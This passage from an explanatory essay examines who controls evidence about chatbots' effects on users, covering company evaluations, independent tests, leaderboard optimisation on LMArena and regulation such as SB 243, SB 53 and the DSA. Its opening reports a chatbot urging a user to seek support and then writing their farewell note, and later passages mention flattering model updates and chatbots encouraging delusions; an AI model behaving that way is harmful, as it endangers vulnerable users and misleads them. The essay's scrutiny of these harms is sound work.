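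A response can follow a safety rule without helping the user. Transluce found that newer models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in one response, for example by urging a user to seek support and then writing the farewell note. That response would pass a test that only checked for the hotline number. None of these tests checks whether the user then seeks help.

A company decides which of its failures to publish. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that few people still used the model. In internal meetings, officials also said that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint. Knowing that second reason could have helped users while they were still talking to GPT-4o.

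OpenAI publishes some bad results. On 29 October 2026, it updated the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures than the version from three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model. Its HealthBench score, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2. Its MentalHealthBench score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. That drop is about three times the standard error OpenAI gives for the new version, so it is probably not noise.

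OpenAI disclosed roughly how much worse the change made results on these tests, but gave no comparative results for flattery, where the change was supposed to help. Users on the free plan therefore can't tell how much they benefited.

### What outsiders can't see

According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), independent evaluators have to take companies' reports on how people use chatbots at face value. They can show that a chatbot can encourage a delusion, but they need chat logs to find out how often it does. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, though not the conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, but it still had to rely on the companies to choose and summarise them.

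Outsiders often can't test the product that people use. Most send messages through the API, a connection meant for software developers, which can leave out the company's usual instructions and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, told Axios that it uses separate classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show sources of support in real time. A test through the API could miss these and make Claude look worse than it is in the app. It could also make a chatbot look better than it is in the app, if the app adds instructions to be friendly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* therefore ran its 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access to study the same difference.

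Models also change or disappear. Nicholls and colleagues warn that companies update them without notice, and cite research in which the same model's safety behaviour reversed when the researchers retested it two months later. Outsiders can no longer test HH, the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, to find out how the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected it.

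Most importantly, outsiders don't see the results of companies' A/B tests. University researchers can recruit their own participants, as Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams did, but they can't randomly assign OpenAI's users to an unreleased version of its chatbot, or follow a million of them long enough to detect a rare harm.

### Who controls the evidence

The best way to judge a study's independence is to ask who designed it, who held the data, and who could have stopped publication. The table starts with the evidence that companies controlled most.

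| Evidence | Design | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI, with clinicians | Synthetic conversations, now public | OpenAI |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Four company researchers and two academics | Real conversations | Company researchers and academics |
| The MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT's voices | Joint | Joint | Joint |
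| mpathic | A company that AI labs pay for advice | Its own test conversations | mpathic |
| Transluce | Transluce | Its own simulations, with usage patterns from two companies | Transluce |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Universities | Their own, now public | Universities |

Company-funded academic work falls between company claims and independent tests, and how independent it is depends on the contract. If the company only pays, and the university designs the study, keeps the data and can publish whatever it finds, the result is nearly independent. If the company selects the data and can veto the paper, the university's name adds little credibility. Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask, even when nobody interferes with the results.

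Outside firms have conflicts of interest too. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that leading AI companies pay mpathic to help improve how their models behave in high-risk conversations. This gives mpathic a reason not to embarrass its clients, and perhaps also to find problems it can be paid to fix. In its release, mpathic reported weak results on eating disorders for every model, so the relationship didn't prevent criticism.

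An independent study isn't necessarily better than a company's own. Nicholls's study is independent, but it mostly collected one response to each message from each model, and all the messages concerned one fictional man. Anthropic's log study drew on far more conversations, all of them real, and its results deserve a good deal of trust because they are unfavourable to Anthropic. A favourable result from the same team would need more checking.

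MentalHealthBench will become more useful if others run it. OpenAI designed it and chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the answers. Because the test is public, a university could have clinicians grade the answers instead and see whether the ranking changes.

### When companies optimise for an outside measure

An independent test can stop being useful once companies train for it. LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers and ranks models by which ones they vote for, and companies advertise their rankings. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. Meta released a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and the released version ranked far lower.

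*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, argued that the problem went beyond one model. It reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before launching Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which the companies could use to learn what voters like. In the paper's experiment, adding such data to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a test of similar prompts.

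LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and methods. It said any developer may submit models for testing, so it isn't unfair if one submits more than others. It also saw nothing wrong with helping developers find the version people prefer. This is a reasonable defence for a site meant to measure preference. Luck also has less effect on a released model's score as the model collects new votes.

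The ranking is a weaker defence if companies present it as evidence that users benefit, because the votes have much the same limits as thumbs-up clicks. Meta did not control those votes, but it could still train a chatbot to win them.

### What regulators and courts can obtain

Regulators can order companies to provide evidence they wouldn't give a university. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companion chatbots. It ordered companies, including OpenAI and Meta according to Axios, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for and monitor harm to users. The answers could include internal results on retention and wellbeing, but the commission doesn't have to publish them, and it can only obtain measurements that a company has made.

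The documents OpenAI must hand over in the lawsuits may show why the company released a version of ChatGPT, or what it told one person. They are less useful for measuring average benefit, because plaintiffs ask for evidence of harm, and much of what they receive may remain confidential.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports will give outsiders a referral count they don't have now, but won't show how many people got help. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis or that the chatbot has become better at noticing them.

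Another California law from the same year, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would not cover a chatbot that made thousands of people slightly lonelier, or one that contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations. An auditor could therefore check a company's compliance with SB 53 thoroughly without learning whether its users are better off.

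The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of serious harm to people's mental wellbeing and to undergo independent audits. It also lets approved researchers request data from them. These duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it, or a search service within it, as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers can request only data that the company holds, which won't include users' reports of how they are three months later unless the company has asked for them.
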